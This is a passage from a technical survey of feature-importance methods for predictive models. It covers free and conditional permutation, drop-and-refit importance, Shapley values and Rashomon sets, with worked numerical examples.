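Reliance can also be defined as the difference between the two losses, which is 2 for the first network. The choice matters when outcomes differ in how predictable they are. If the noise in the small example had a variance of 4 instead of 1, the difference would still be 2, but the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5. The ratio doesn't depend on the units of the outcome, but it is undefined for a model with zero loss. It can also fall below 1, for example when a model's predictions rise with an input that actually lowers the outcome.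 Scrambling the input then improves the predictions. Fisher and colleagues show that in many such cases the same class contains a model that ignores the input and predicts at least as well.

### Averaging over pairs of cases

To estimate the switched loss from $n$ cases, Fisher and colleagues combine every case with every other:

$$\hat e_{\text{switch}}(f)=\sum_{a\neq b}\frac{L\big(f,(y_b,x_{1a},x_{2b})\big)}{n(n-1)}.$$

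With 1,000 cases, this means running the model 999,000 times. A faster estimator, which needs only 1,000 runs, splits the data in half and swaps the values of $X_1$ between the first cases of the two halves, then between the second cases, and so on.

Breiman's single shuffle is close to these estimators but slightly biased, because a random shuffle leaves, on average, one case in its original place. In the small example, the expected loss after shuffling is 2.8 with ten cases and 2.998 with 1,000, instead of 3. The all-pairs formula removes this bias by never pairing a case with itself.

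Statisticians call an average of this kind, over all pairs of cases, a U-statistic. Each term mixes two independent cases, so its expected value is exactly $e_{\text{switch}}$, and so is the expected value of the average. The size of the error is harder to work out because the pairs overlap: with 1,000 cases, each case appears in 1,998 of the terms. But the all-pairs average is also what one gets by averaging the split-half estimator over every possible ordering of the cases. In any one ordering, the swapped pairs don't overlap, so standard bounds for independent terms apply, and they carry over to the all-pairs average. If the loss always lies between 0 and $B$ and $n$ is even, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is within

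$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the true switched loss. For a classifier's error rate, $B$ is 1, so 1,000 cases give an estimate within 6.1 percentage points with 95% probability.

These guarantees apply to the two losses separately. The ratio of the losses can be slightly biased, though the bias disappears as $n$ grows. The guarantees also require that the model was fixed before anyone looked at the cases, which normally means using held-out data. Fisher and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for all models in a class at once, so an analyst can use the same data to train a model and measure its reliance on an input if the sample is large enough given how flexible the class is. For a large neural network, held-out data are safer.

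### Cases that never occur

The main objection to permutation importance concerns correlated inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces records of pregnant men. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

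The small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the variables are normally distributed, and add two hidden units to the network that together contribute

$$10\,r(x_1-x_2-2)+10\,r(x_2-x_1-2),$$

where $r$ is the rectifier. This is zero unless the inputs differ by more than 2, which happens in about eight real cases in a million. The loss and nearly all the predictions therefore stay the same. After shuffling, however, the inputs differ by more than 2 in 16% of cases, and the loss rises to 14.4 instead of 3. Even a very large data set would hardly distinguish the two networks, yet one has almost five times the reliance of the other.

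To find out whether trained models behave like this, Hooker and Mentch simulated ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the outcome

$$Y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\text{noise}.$$

They trained random forests, linear regressions and neural networks with 20 hidden units on 2,000 cases, and repeated the simulation 50 times. All three kinds of model ranked the inputs by their coefficients when the inputs were independent. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked both above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and frequently above $x_9$, which has a larger one. Linear regression still gave the correct order. Shuffling the inputs of the true equation would also give the correct order, because each score would be twice the squared coefficient times the input's variance, whatever the correlations.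 The inflated scores therefore came from shuffling combined with what the forests and networks had learned.

In another version, $x_1$ and $x_2$ had coefficients of 0.8, so they should have tied with $x_8$ for the third to fifth places from the bottom, an average rank of 4. Larger samples removed the inflation when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the average rank fell as the sample grew to 5,000 cases and never went below 5.

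Hooker and Mentch found that forests and networks went wrong in different ways when two inputs were correlated and only $x_1$ affected the outcome. No training cases combined a large $x_1$ with a small $x_2$, so for that combination each tree predicted the average of cases from the edge of the data. Depending on which input the tree had split on, both inputs might be large in those cases, or both small. The forest's predictions there therefore varied with $x_2$, which made $x_2$ look important even though it had no effect on the outcome. The networks showed no such consistent error, but the predictions of 100 networks trained on the same kind of data differed much more when the inputs were far from the data than when they were near it. Part of an importance score computed from one network is therefore due to chance in training.

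### A test that cleared the networks

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-input simulation and found the inflation in random forests but not in neural networks. In the networks, the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ stayed close to their values for independent inputs. The networks had learned the equation almost perfectly, with a squared error of about 0.01, the variance of the noise, compared with 0.12 for the forests. The results probably differed because a network can extrapolate correctly when the true function is simple and the training goes well, but nothing guarantees that it will.

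Borgonovo and colleagues nevertheless count the networks' scores as too high, because their "ground truth" for $x_1$ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises to 0.9. This "ground truth" measures only the information in $x_1$ that the other inputs lack. The correct value for the rise in the model's loss when $x_1$ is scrambled is 0.167 at any correlation, so the networks' scores were about right by that measure. A gap between the two kinds of score is therefore not, by itself, evidence of extrapolation error.

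The same caution applies to Borgonovo and colleagues' analysis of Boston house prices. In a network with two hidden layers, the score for access to highways was about 300% higher with free shuffling than with their restricted version. The gap is even wider in the small example, although the network there extrapolates perfectly. They judged that extrapolation had little effect on the Boston network overall. The failure is much clearer in their linear regression with interaction terms. Freely shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its squared loss by about 220, although always predicting the average price would give a loss of only about 84. Restricted shuffling raised the loss by 0.72.

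They suggest comparing the distribution of the model's predictions before and after shuffling, since a long new tail is a sign of extrapolation. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a formal test that gives each input a p-value for whether extrapolation has inflated its score. In simulations, the test correctly gave high p-values for inputs that were independent of the others.

### Shuffling among similar cases

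Strobl and colleagues examined what shuffling an input tests. If an input is independent of both the outcome and the other inputs, shuffling it changes nothing, so its expected importance is zero. A positive score can therefore arise because the input is related to the outcome or only because it is related to the other inputs. In their example, hospitals with more surgical complications have higher mortality, but only because they treat sicker patients. Among equally ill patients, the association disappears.

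Their remedy is to shuffle an input only among cases with similar values of the other inputs. In the notation of the switched loss, case $a$ must have the same $X_2$ as case $b$:

$$e_{\text{cond}}(f)=\mathbb E\big[L\big(f,(Y^{b},X_1^{a},X_2^{b})\big)\,\big|\,X_2^{a}=X_2^{b}\big].$$

Fisher and colleagues extend model reliance in the same way, to measure how much a model relies on information in $X_1$ that $X_2$ does not provide. In the small example, once $X_2$ is known, the variance of $X_1$ is $1-0.9^2=0.19$. The original and the borrowed value each add 0.19 to the error, so the loss is $1+2\times0.19=1.38$, and the conditional reliance is 1.38 instead of 3.

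| Network | Loss | Reliance on $X_1$, free shuffling | Reliance on $X_1$, conditional shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 |
| The same with two extra units | 1.00 | 14.4 | 1.38 |
| $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$ | 1.05 | 1.52 | 1.18 |

The conditional version gives the first two networks the same score because it evaluates them only where there are data. It still gives the third network, which uses $X_1$ less, a different score.

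The rise of 0.38 is twice the drop-and-refit importance of 0.19, because shuffling also adds the variance of the borrowed value. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) includes a factor of one half in its definition, which makes the two measures equal here.

### Cells, matches and residuals

On real data, few cases share exactly the same values of all the other inputs, so every estimator of conditional importance needs some approximation. Strobl and colleagues based theirs on the forest's trees, each of which splits inputs at certain cutpoints. They extended all the cutpoints of the other inputs across the whole space to form a grid, then shuffled the values of $X_j$ within each cell.

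They tested this on 12 inputs, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with one another. Free shuffling greatly overrated the correlated inputs, including one with no effect on the outcome, and shuffling within cells reduced the problem without removing it. With shuffling within cells, $X_1$, which was correlated with three other inputs, scored almost the same as $X_5$, which was independent and had a coefficient of the same size. Strobl and colleagues saw this as a success, but exact conditioning would leave only 13% of the variance of $X_1$, so its score should have been far lower. The cells were probably too coarse to hold the other inputs fixed. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns more generally that with many other inputs, cells must be wide to contain enough cases, and shuffling within them can still require a lot of extrapolation.

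For other models, the most direct approach is matching, which takes the all-pairs average over only the pairs whose other inputs agree. A combination shared by $k$ cases produces $k(k-1)$ pairs, so common combinations would count too much unless each pair gets a weight of $1/(k-1)$. Matching works for a few yes-or-no inputs. With continuous inputs, exact matches are rare, so the analyst has to accept near matches or give less weight to pairs that are less alike.

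A third approach trains a second model to predict $X_1$ from the other inputs and shuffles only that model's errors, known as residuals. In the small example, the best prediction of $X_1$ is $0.9X_2$. A case with $x_1=2.1$ and $x_2=2$ has a prediction of 1.8 and a residual of 0.3. If it receives a residual of $-0.4$ from another case, its new $x_1$ is $1.8-0.4=1.4$, which is plausible next to $x_2=2$. Doing this for all cases gives a loss of 1.38.

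Shuffling residuals is valid only if their distribution does not depend on the other inputs. This holds for jointly normal variables, as *Disentangled Feature Importance* notes, but not in general. For a yes-or-no input coded as 0 or 1, adding another case's residual to a prediction of 0.8 can give 1.1. Borgonovo and colleagues found a milder problem with two strongly correlated inputs between 0 and 1, where some new points fell outside that range. They therefore convert each input to a normal scale by rank, shuffle the residuals on that scale and convert back, which keeps every value within the observed range. The new cases follow the original distribution exactly if the inputs are jointly normal on the converted scale.

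Other methods draw new values from an estimated conditional distribution. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package, includes a fast sampler that assumes normality and handles only numerical inputs, and a slower one based on random forests that also handles categorical inputs.

### False alarms from useless inputs

Free shuffling can also give a positive score to an input that adds no predictive information beyond the other inputs. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) proved this for linear models. Suppose $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$, with the same correlation of 0.9 between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a network trained on a limited sample has learned $0.9x_1+0.1x_2$. Its loss is 1.002. Shuffling $X_2$ freely raises the loss to 1.020, and more test data only make this small rise more statistically significant. The score correctly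 reflects the network's slight reliance on $X_2$, but it would be wrong to conclude that $X_2$ helps to predict $Y$ once $X_1$ is known. Under conditional shuffling, the loss stays at exactly 1.002.

Chamma and colleagues tested conditional shuffling on a deep neural network, using random forests to predict each input from the others and then shuffling the residuals. They simulated 300 cases with 100 inputs in ten correlated blocks and ran the experiment 100 times. As the correlation within blocks rose to 0.8, too many useless inputs came out as significant under free shuffling, whereas conditional shuffling kept the rate at the intended 5%. However, both methods ranked useful inputs above useless ones almost equally well.

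Chamma and colleagues also analysed data on 8,357 volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large health study. When a network predicted age, conditional shuffling rejected 16 of the 66 brain measurements that free shuffling had found important. They attribute this to correlations between the measurements, but nobody knows which of the 16 were really useless.

Later work has cast doubt on the test Chamma and colleagues used, which divides the average rise in loss by its standard deviation and compares the result with a normal distribution. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Reyero-Lobo and colleagues that standard t-tests are invalid here because the variance vanishes. A well-trained network makes little use of a useless input, so shuffling that input barely changes its predictions. The average rise and its standard deviation then both shrink towards zero, and their ratio need not follow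 a normal distribution. Simulations show that the test can work in practice, but its p-values have a weaker basis than Chamma and colleagues thought.

A more reassuring result from the same work is that a useless input can be recognised if either the network or the method for generating new values is good. Statisticians call this double robustness. If the network ignores $X_2$, then $X_2$ scores zero however crude the new values are. If the new values come from the correct conditional distribution, $X_2$ scores zero even when the network uses it, as in the example of $0.9x_1+0.1x_2$. Double robustness doesn't make the scores of useful inputs accurate.

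Some recent work looks at single cases. *LUCID* (2026) measures how far a case's prediction moves, in squared terms, when the input takes other values that are plausible for that case. In the small example, the score of $X_1$ is

$$I_1(x)=0.19+(x_1-0.9x_2)^2.$$

For a case with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$, this is 0.20. With $x_2=0$, it is 1.19, because $X_2$ then predicts $X_1$ much less accurately. The average over all cases is 0.38, the same as the conditional rise in loss.

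Precise estimates remain difficult when inputs are strongly correlated. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) studied a related measure that divides predictive accuracy among the inputs by adding them in different orders and averaging their contributions. Its 95% confidence intervals for a correlated pair contained the true value only 77% and 70% of the time. This measure can also disagree with conditional permutation, although both are called "conditional". In that simulation, $X_2$ had no effect on the model's output but scored 1.28 because it carried information about $X_1$, whereas conditional permutation would give it zero.

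### When two inputs are nearly copies

Conditioning can make two useful inputs both look unimportant. If the correlation in the small example rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the conditional reliance on each input falls from 1.38 to 1.04, although the two together still account for most of the variation in $Y$. An analyst who discarded both for their low scores would lose nearly all ability to predict $Y$. Chamma and colleagues state that two highly correlated inputs both have zero conditional importance. This is exactly true only when each input can be calculated exactly from the other, but the scores get close to zero well before that point. They stress that the problem comes from the definition of conditional importance, so a better estimator would not solve it.

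One remedy is to score the two inputs as a group. The definition of Fisher and colleagues already allows $X_1$ to stand for several variables, whose values then move together from one case to another. Because the two values stay paired, this creates no impossible combinations of the two inputs. At a correlation of 0.99, it raises the loss from 1 to 8.96. But the analyst must decide which inputs to group, and the group's score does not show how much of the importance belongs to each input.

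*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* describes the low conditional scores as underestimates, while Strobl and colleagues described the high scores from free shuffling as overestimates. Both descriptions depend on what importance is taken to mean. Some of the researchers behind the conditional method later conceded in a letter, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, that high scores for inputs that are merely correlated with influential ones are "not outright wrong", because importance has more than one meaning. Such scores can be useful in genetics, where *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* notes that correlated markers may help researchers locate the variant that matters.

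Free shuffling is the right choice for an auditor who wants to know what a particular model uses. If a lender's model relies on both income and a near-copy of income, a low score for each would hide that reliance. Free shuffling also suits an engineer who wants to know what happens if a sensor fails or a database mixes up its records. The strange combinations of inputs would then occur in practice, so the model's behaviour on them matters. For most other purposes, analysts using free shuffling should check for extrapolation.

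Conditional shuffling suits a hospital that already has most of a patient's measurements and wants to know whether one more test provides new information. It is also better for a scientist asking whether a biomarker is associated with a disease among patients who are otherwise alike. But low scores on several tests do not justify cancelling them all at once, since each may score low because the others provide the same information.

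## From 2017: the accuracy lost by the best model that lacks the input

Conditional shuffling still measures an input's importance to one fitted network. A hospital that wants to stop paying for a laboratory test needs to know how much worse the best possible predictions would be without it. Williamson and colleagues call this difference intrinsic importance, and it is a property of the population rather than of any one network.

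Suppose all variables and the noise in the small example are normally distributed. The best model without $X_1$ is then $1.9x_2$, whose loss of 1.19 is 0.19 above the minimum of 1. The intrinsic importance of $X_1$ is therefore 0.19, or 4% of the variance of $Y$, regardless of which network an analyst has trained.

### Training with and without the input

In practice nobody knows the two best models, so analysts train substitutes for them. Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, turned the old idea of removing an input and retraining into a procedure with error bars, which they called LOCO, for "leave one covariate out". The analyst splits the data at random and uses the first half to train one model $\hat f$ with all the inputs and another, $\hat f_{-j}$, without input $j$. For each case in the second half, the analyst then computes the excess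 error

$$\Delta_j=|Y-\hat f_{-j}(X)|-|Y-\hat f(X)|.$$

The average of $\Delta_j$ is the importance of input $j$. If $s$ is the standard deviation of $\Delta_j$ over the $n/2$ cases, the 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n/2}$.

Lei and colleagues also proposed using the median of $\Delta_j$, which a few very large errors can't distort. Simple tests for the median, such as one that counts how often $\Delta_j$ is positive, are valid in samples of any size. In the small example, the two best models give an average $\Delta_1$ of only 0.07. Leaving out $X_1$ makes the prediction worse for 57% of cases and better for the rest.

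They tried the median version on simulated data with 200 cases and 500 inputs, of which only five mattered. On the first half of the data, the lasso, a form of linear regression that drops many inputs, kept all five and 12 useless ones. On the second half, the intervals for the five useful inputs were well above zero, and those for the other 12 were around zero.

These intervals describe only the two models trained on the first half of the data. If the model without input $j$ happens to train poorly, the input can look more important than it is, and adding cases to the second half would narrow the interval without correcting that error.

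### Confidence intervals for the population

Williamson and colleagues gave conditions under which the same kind of comparison estimates the intrinsic importance itself. Their estimate is the measured accuracy of a flexible model trained on all inputs, minus that of one trained without input $j$. Flexible models learn slowly, but their errors have little effect on this estimate because accuracy changes very little near its maximum. For squared loss, a model $f$ exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly the average of $(f-f_0)^2$. If its predictions typically differ from those of $f_0$ by 0.1, its loss is only 0.01 too high.

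The theory requires the typical prediction error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the number of cases, $n$, grows. With 10,000 cases, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1. Its square, 0.01, equals $1/\sqrt n$, which is the scale of sampling error. If the prediction error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, its square therefore becomes negligible beside the chance variation that the interval already covers.

The analyst must also test each model on cases it was not trained on. Williamson and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, which divides the data into, say, five parts, trains both models on four of them, and measures their accuracy on the fifth. This is repeated with each part held out in turn, and the results are averaged. In simulations with up to 4,000 cases, the 95% confidence intervals from random forests contained the true value less than 95% of the time without cross-fitting, but their coverage approached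 95% with it as the sample grew.

The width of the interval depends on how much the difference between the two squared errors varies from case to case. In the small example, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.91, so with 1,000 evaluation cases the interval is about $0.19\pm0.06$.

### When the true importance is zero

The interval fails for a useless input, much as the test of Chamma and colleagues did. The best models with and without that input are the same function, so their errors are equal in every case and the difference has no variance. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) illustrates the problem with a simpler estimate, the square of a sample mean. The estimate is approximately normal and its error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ if the true mean is not zero, but it follows a chi-square distribution and shrinks like $1/n$ if the true mean is zero.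 When the true mean is close to zero, the estimate's behaviour is between the two.

Williamson and colleagues solve this by measuring the accuracy of the two models on separate sets of cases. Each accuracy then has its own sampling error, which remains even when the models coincide, so the difference is approximately normal even for a useless input. The interval is much wider, however, because the noise in the outcomes no longer cancels. In the small example, with 500 evaluation cases for each model, it grows from $0.19\pm0.06$ to $0.19\pm0.19$, so an input that was clearly useful is now barely distinguishable from a useless one. Verdinelli and Wasserman use the same cases for both models and widen the interval by a fixed formula, but they consider this basically the same remedy.

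A test against zero can detect an importance too small to matter, so Williamson and colleagues let the analyst choose a higher threshold.

They applied the method to 611 laboratory-made versions of HIV to find which viral features predict whether an antibody can neutralise the virus. They measured how much each of 13 groups of features improved predictions based on the infected person's geographic region. The sites that bind CD4, the receptor through which HIV enters cells, were among the five most important groups, as biologists expected, with a p-value of $7\times10^{-9}$. Two measures of accuracy gave similar leading groups but very different importance scores and p-values. Since the analysis considered each group without the other 12, it does not show whether a group adds anything once the others are known.

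### Why conditional shuffling gives exactly twice as much

In the small example, the conditional rise of 0.38 is twice the drop-and-refit importance of 0.19. The same factor of two holds for the best model of any process under squared loss. Among cases with the same value $x_2$ of the other inputs, the best prediction $f_0(X_1,x_2)$ varies with $X_1$, with average $m$ and variance $v$.

1. The best model without $X_1$ predicts $m$ for all these cases. It misses $f_0(X_1,x_2)$ by $v$ in mean square, so its loss is the noise plus $v$.
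2. Conditional shuffling replaces $X_1$ by the value $X_1'$ of another such case, so the model predicts $f_0(X_1',x_2)$. The old and new predictions are independent, and each has variance $v$. Their squared difference therefore averages $2v$, and the loss is the noise plus $2v$.

The factor of two remains after averaging over $x_2$. The retrained model always predicts the middle of the range, which is the safest prediction. The shuffled model's predictions are scattered randomly across the range, so the spread adds to its error a second time.

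Analysts can therefore estimate a well-trained network's drop-and-refit importance without retraining, by halving its conditional score. But the rule fails for models other than the best one. For example, the network $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$ has a conditional rise of 0.19, and halving it gives 0.095, only half the true drop-and-refit importance. The rule also depends on squared loss. With absolute error, the two rises in the small example are 0.139 and 0.073, a ratio of 1.92 rather than 2.

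### Inputs that mask each other

Like conditional importance, drop-and-refit importance is low for inputs that share their information. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) objects that LOCO measures only each variable's separate contribution and misses the value of the group. Sun and Raskutti (2024), in *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping*, had this problem when they used 7,384 hourly records from a gas turbine in Turkey to predict nitrogen oxide emissions from nine sensor measurements. All nine had low importance because they were strongly correlated.

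An engineer who wants to know what goes along with high emissions learns little from nine low scores. One solution is to score the inputs as a group, and two others keep a separate score for each input.

**Removing the correlation.** Verdinelli and Wasserman ask what the drop-and-refit importance would be if the input were independent of the others and the relationship between inputs and outcome stayed the same. Write $\mu(x,z)$ for the average of $Y$ when the input is $x$ and the others are $z$, and let $p$ stand for the distribution of each. The decorrelated importance is

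$$\psi_0=\iint\big(\mu(x,z)-\mu_0(z)\big)^2p(x)\,p(z)\,dx\,dz,\qquad \mu_0(z)=\int\mu(x,z)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

In the small example, $\mu_0(x_2)=x_2$, so the difference inside the integral is $x_1$ and $\psi_0$ is 1, whatever the correlation.

This reply has the same problem as free shuffling, because the formula uses $\mu$ at combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur. Verdinelli and Wasserman found that estimates without further assumptions can behave poorly, so they assume a simpler form, such as $\mu(x,z)=\beta x+f(z)$, in which the input has a constant slope and the other inputs can have any effect. The importance is then $\beta^2$ times the variance of the input. To estimate $\beta$, the analyst predicts both $Y$ and the input from the other inputs, then regresses the errors of the first prediction on those of the second.

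Correlation still makes $\beta$ hard to estimate. In the small example with 1,000 cases, the standard error of $\beta$ is 0.03 for independent inputs, 0.07 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.22 at 0.99. With a perfect correlation, no amount of data can determine $\beta$. In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman defend this result as correct, since the data then contain no information about the input's separate role. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) disputes that importance should always be free of correlation, because whether it should be depends on what one wants to measure. If the hospital wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by cancelling the test, a score of 1 would be far too high.

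**Averaging over subsets.** The other reply uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in loss that the best model achieves with only the inputs in $S$, compared with always predicting the average of $Y$. The analyst adds the inputs one by one in every possible order, and gives each input its average contribution:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big).$$

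In the small example, $X_1$ contributes 3.61 when it comes first and 0.19 when it comes second, so it gets the average, 1.9. $X_2$ also gets 1.9, and together they account for the full reduction of 3.8.

| Correlation | $X_1$ alone | Drop-and-refit | Decorrelated | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.99 | 3.96 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

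According to Shapley values, the gas turbine's most important input was the temperature at its inlet, and humidity and air pressure mattered little. Earlier studies had reached similar conclusions.

The Shapley value lacks a direct interpretation. In the small example, $X_1$ scores 1.9, but neither removing nor adding it changes the loss by that amount. An input can also receive credit when it adds nothing to the others. If $Y$ were $X_1$ plus noise, $X_2$ would still get 0.405 of the total of 1, because it is a good substitute when $X_1$ is missing. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, point out that this is not an error, since the measure is designed to share credit. But it makes the scores an unsafe basis for discarding inputs, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer and colleagues to that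 use. Duplicating a column also changes the scores. If $X_1$ is recorded twice in the small example, the two copies together get 2.47 and $X_2$ falls to 1.33.

Exact Shapley values require a model for every subset of the inputs. SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), requires only one model. For each subset, it averages that model's output over possible values of the missing inputs and measures the loss of the averaged prediction. For the best model in the small example, SAGE again gives each input 1.9.

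The results for other models depend on where the missing values come from. For the network $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$, if the analyst draws the missing values from cases that resemble the current one in the known inputs, both inputs get 1.875, so the scores don't show that the network gives more weight to $X_2$. If the analyst draws them independently of the known inputs, which is easier, $X_1$ gets 0.975 and $X_2$ gets 2.775. The first method's scores stay close to the population's values. The second method's scores reflect what the network does, but depend on its output for unrealistic combinations of inputs.

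### Cheaper refits for neural networks

Computing every drop-and-refit importance for a hospital model with 42 inputs requires 43 networks. At an hour each, training them takes almost two days. Exact Shapley values would require more than four trillion networks. Replacing an input by its mean avoids retraining, but in the small example it gives an importance of 1 instead of 0.19.

Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, start from mean substitution and correct it. Their method, LazyVI, works as follows:

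1. Train the network once on all inputs.
2. Replace input $j$ by its mean and record the resulting error $e_i$ for each training case.
3. For each case, compute the vector $g_i$, which contains the derivative of the output with respect to every weight.
4. Find the change $\omega$ in the weights that minimises
$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(e_i-\omega^{\mathsf T}g_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2.$$
5. Add $\omega$ to the weights and measure the loss on held-out cases.

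The fourth step treats the output as a linear function of the weights, so it is an ordinary regression with a penalty on large weight changes and can be solved directly. Suppose the model in the small example is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with both weights equal to 1. With $X_1$ at its mean of 0, the error is $X_1$ plus the noise, and the derivative with respect to $w_2$ is $x_2$. Regressing the error on this derivative without a penalty raises $w_2$ by 0.9 to 1.9, which gives the best model without $X_1$. With $\lambda=0.1$, $w_2$ rises only to 1.82 and the importance is 0.197. As $\lambda$ grows, the importance approaches 1, the score from mean substitution.

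The linear approximation is not exact for a real network, but Gao and colleagues proved that for wide networks, under technical conditions, the error in the estimated importance shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$. The approximation must start from the trained network, because estimates that started from random weights were much less accurate. In a forecast of winter rainfall in the southwestern United States from ten indices of ocean temperature, mean substitution drastically overestimated the importance of two strongly correlated El Niño indices, while LazyVI's estimates stayed close to those from retraining.

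Sun and Raskutti used a simpler shortcut that, like Moody's, starts retraining from the existing weights. They fixed the input at its mean, continued ordinary training of the full network, and stopped when the loss on separate validation cases no longer improved. Stopping early limits both overfitting and computation. Unlike LazyVI, the method also works for boosted decision trees.

In their tests with 5,000 cases, it was about as precise as LazyVI and much faster, because LazyVI had to choose $\lambda$ by repeated fitting. The intervals from networks contained the true importance close to 95% of the time, but much less often when the true importance was zero, as the theory predicts.

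| Shortcut and task | Speed compared with retraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LazyVI, four inputs and 1,000 cases | 0.6 seconds instead of 7.5 | Low bias and about 95% coverage, like retraining |
| LazyVI, removing many of 220 ocean temperatures | 1.8 seconds instead of 3.2 | Close to retraining |
| One training step from the full network, images of digits | 5 times as fast | Nearly identical to retraining |
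| Early stopping, Shapley values for ten inputs | 2 to 3 times as fast | Closer to retraining than mean substitution |

Gao and colleagues ran the first three tests, and Sun and Raskutti ran the last. The gains are useful but modest, and most of these networks were small enough to retrain in seconds. In the image test, retrained networks stayed fairly accurate until about three quarters of the pixels were removed, while accuracy under mean substitution declined steadily.

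### Refitting without training

Tabular foundation models make most of this effort unnecessary on small and medium-sized tables. TabPFN, an early example, is a transformer trained once on about ten million artificial data sets. An analyst gives it a table of cases with known outcomes, together with the new cases, and it predicts the new outcomes in a single run without changing its weights. Refitting without an input therefore means deleting a column and running the model again.

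*Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) used this to compute LOCO, and also Shapley values with exact refits instead of the usual averaging over missing inputs. The refits can take less computation than the averaging. With $n$ known cases, $n$ new cases and $M$ subsets of the inputs, the refits take about $2n^2M$ units of computation, while averaging over $L$ values of the missing inputs takes about $n^2(1+LM)$, which is already more when $L=2$. The version of TabPFN used in the paper was limited to about 1,000 known cases. According to *TabPFN* (2025), the developers of the 2025 version reported that it outperformed all previous methods on tables of up to 10,000 cases.

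Refits that take little compute are useful only if the resulting scores are accurate. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested the scores' accuracy in November 2026 on simulated data with known population importance. Tabular foundation models generally matched boosted trees and often did better. Their advantage was clearest for the importance of each input by itself. For drop-and-refit importance, they were better on average at ranking the inputs and estimating the sizes of the scores, but often no better at identifying which inputs mattered.

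The design may have favoured the foundation models. When the researchers refitted the boosted trees on fewer inputs, they kept the settings chosen for the full set, which may not suit the smaller problem. Choosing new settings each time would have made the comparison fairer, but the trees would then have needed even more computation relative to the foundation models.

### Models near the two optima

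Even fast and precise refits compare only the best model that has the input with the best model that lacks it. An importance of 0.19 means that no model that ignores $X_1$ can have a loss below 1.19. A model with a loss of 1.05 must therefore use $X_1$, but the score doesn't show how much. The networks $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$ and $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$ both have that loss, but their model reliance on $X_1$ is 1.52 and 5.14, respectively. Measuring how much reliance can vary among nearly optimal models requires examining those models.

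## 2018 and 2019: the range of importance over all good models

Breiman drew attention to this kind of variation in the year he introduced random forests. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) named the Rashomon effect, in which many different models in a class have about the same error, close to the minimum. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident.

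Breiman's simplest example was linear regression. An analyst who wants to use five variables out of 30 has about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. To illustrate, he wrote out three such equations. The first used variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, the second 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears twice, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other.

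Breiman found the same thing with neural networks. He trained a small network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, each time from different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct minima. They had about equal test error, but each implied a different relationship between the inputs and the outcome.

Breiman suggested combining many of the competing models into one. In a study of toxic chemicals that he cited, an average of many logistic regressions was more accurate and more stable than a single one. But many different averages may also predict equally well, and we would then have the same problem of choosing among them.

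Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) raised that objection in *Model Class Reliance* and proposed reporting the whole range of importance among the good models instead of settling on one model. They published the final version in 2019 as *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*.

### The Rashomon set

The analyst first fixes a model class $\mathcal F$, such as all linear models, and a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ whose loss serves as the benchmark. The analyst also chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$, the extra loss that a model may have and still count as good. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class that meets this standard:

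$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\big\{f\in\mathcal F:\ e_{\text{orig}}(f)-e_{\text{orig}}(f_{\text{ref}})\le\epsilon\big\}.$$

Model class reliance (MCR) is the lowest and highest model reliance in this set:

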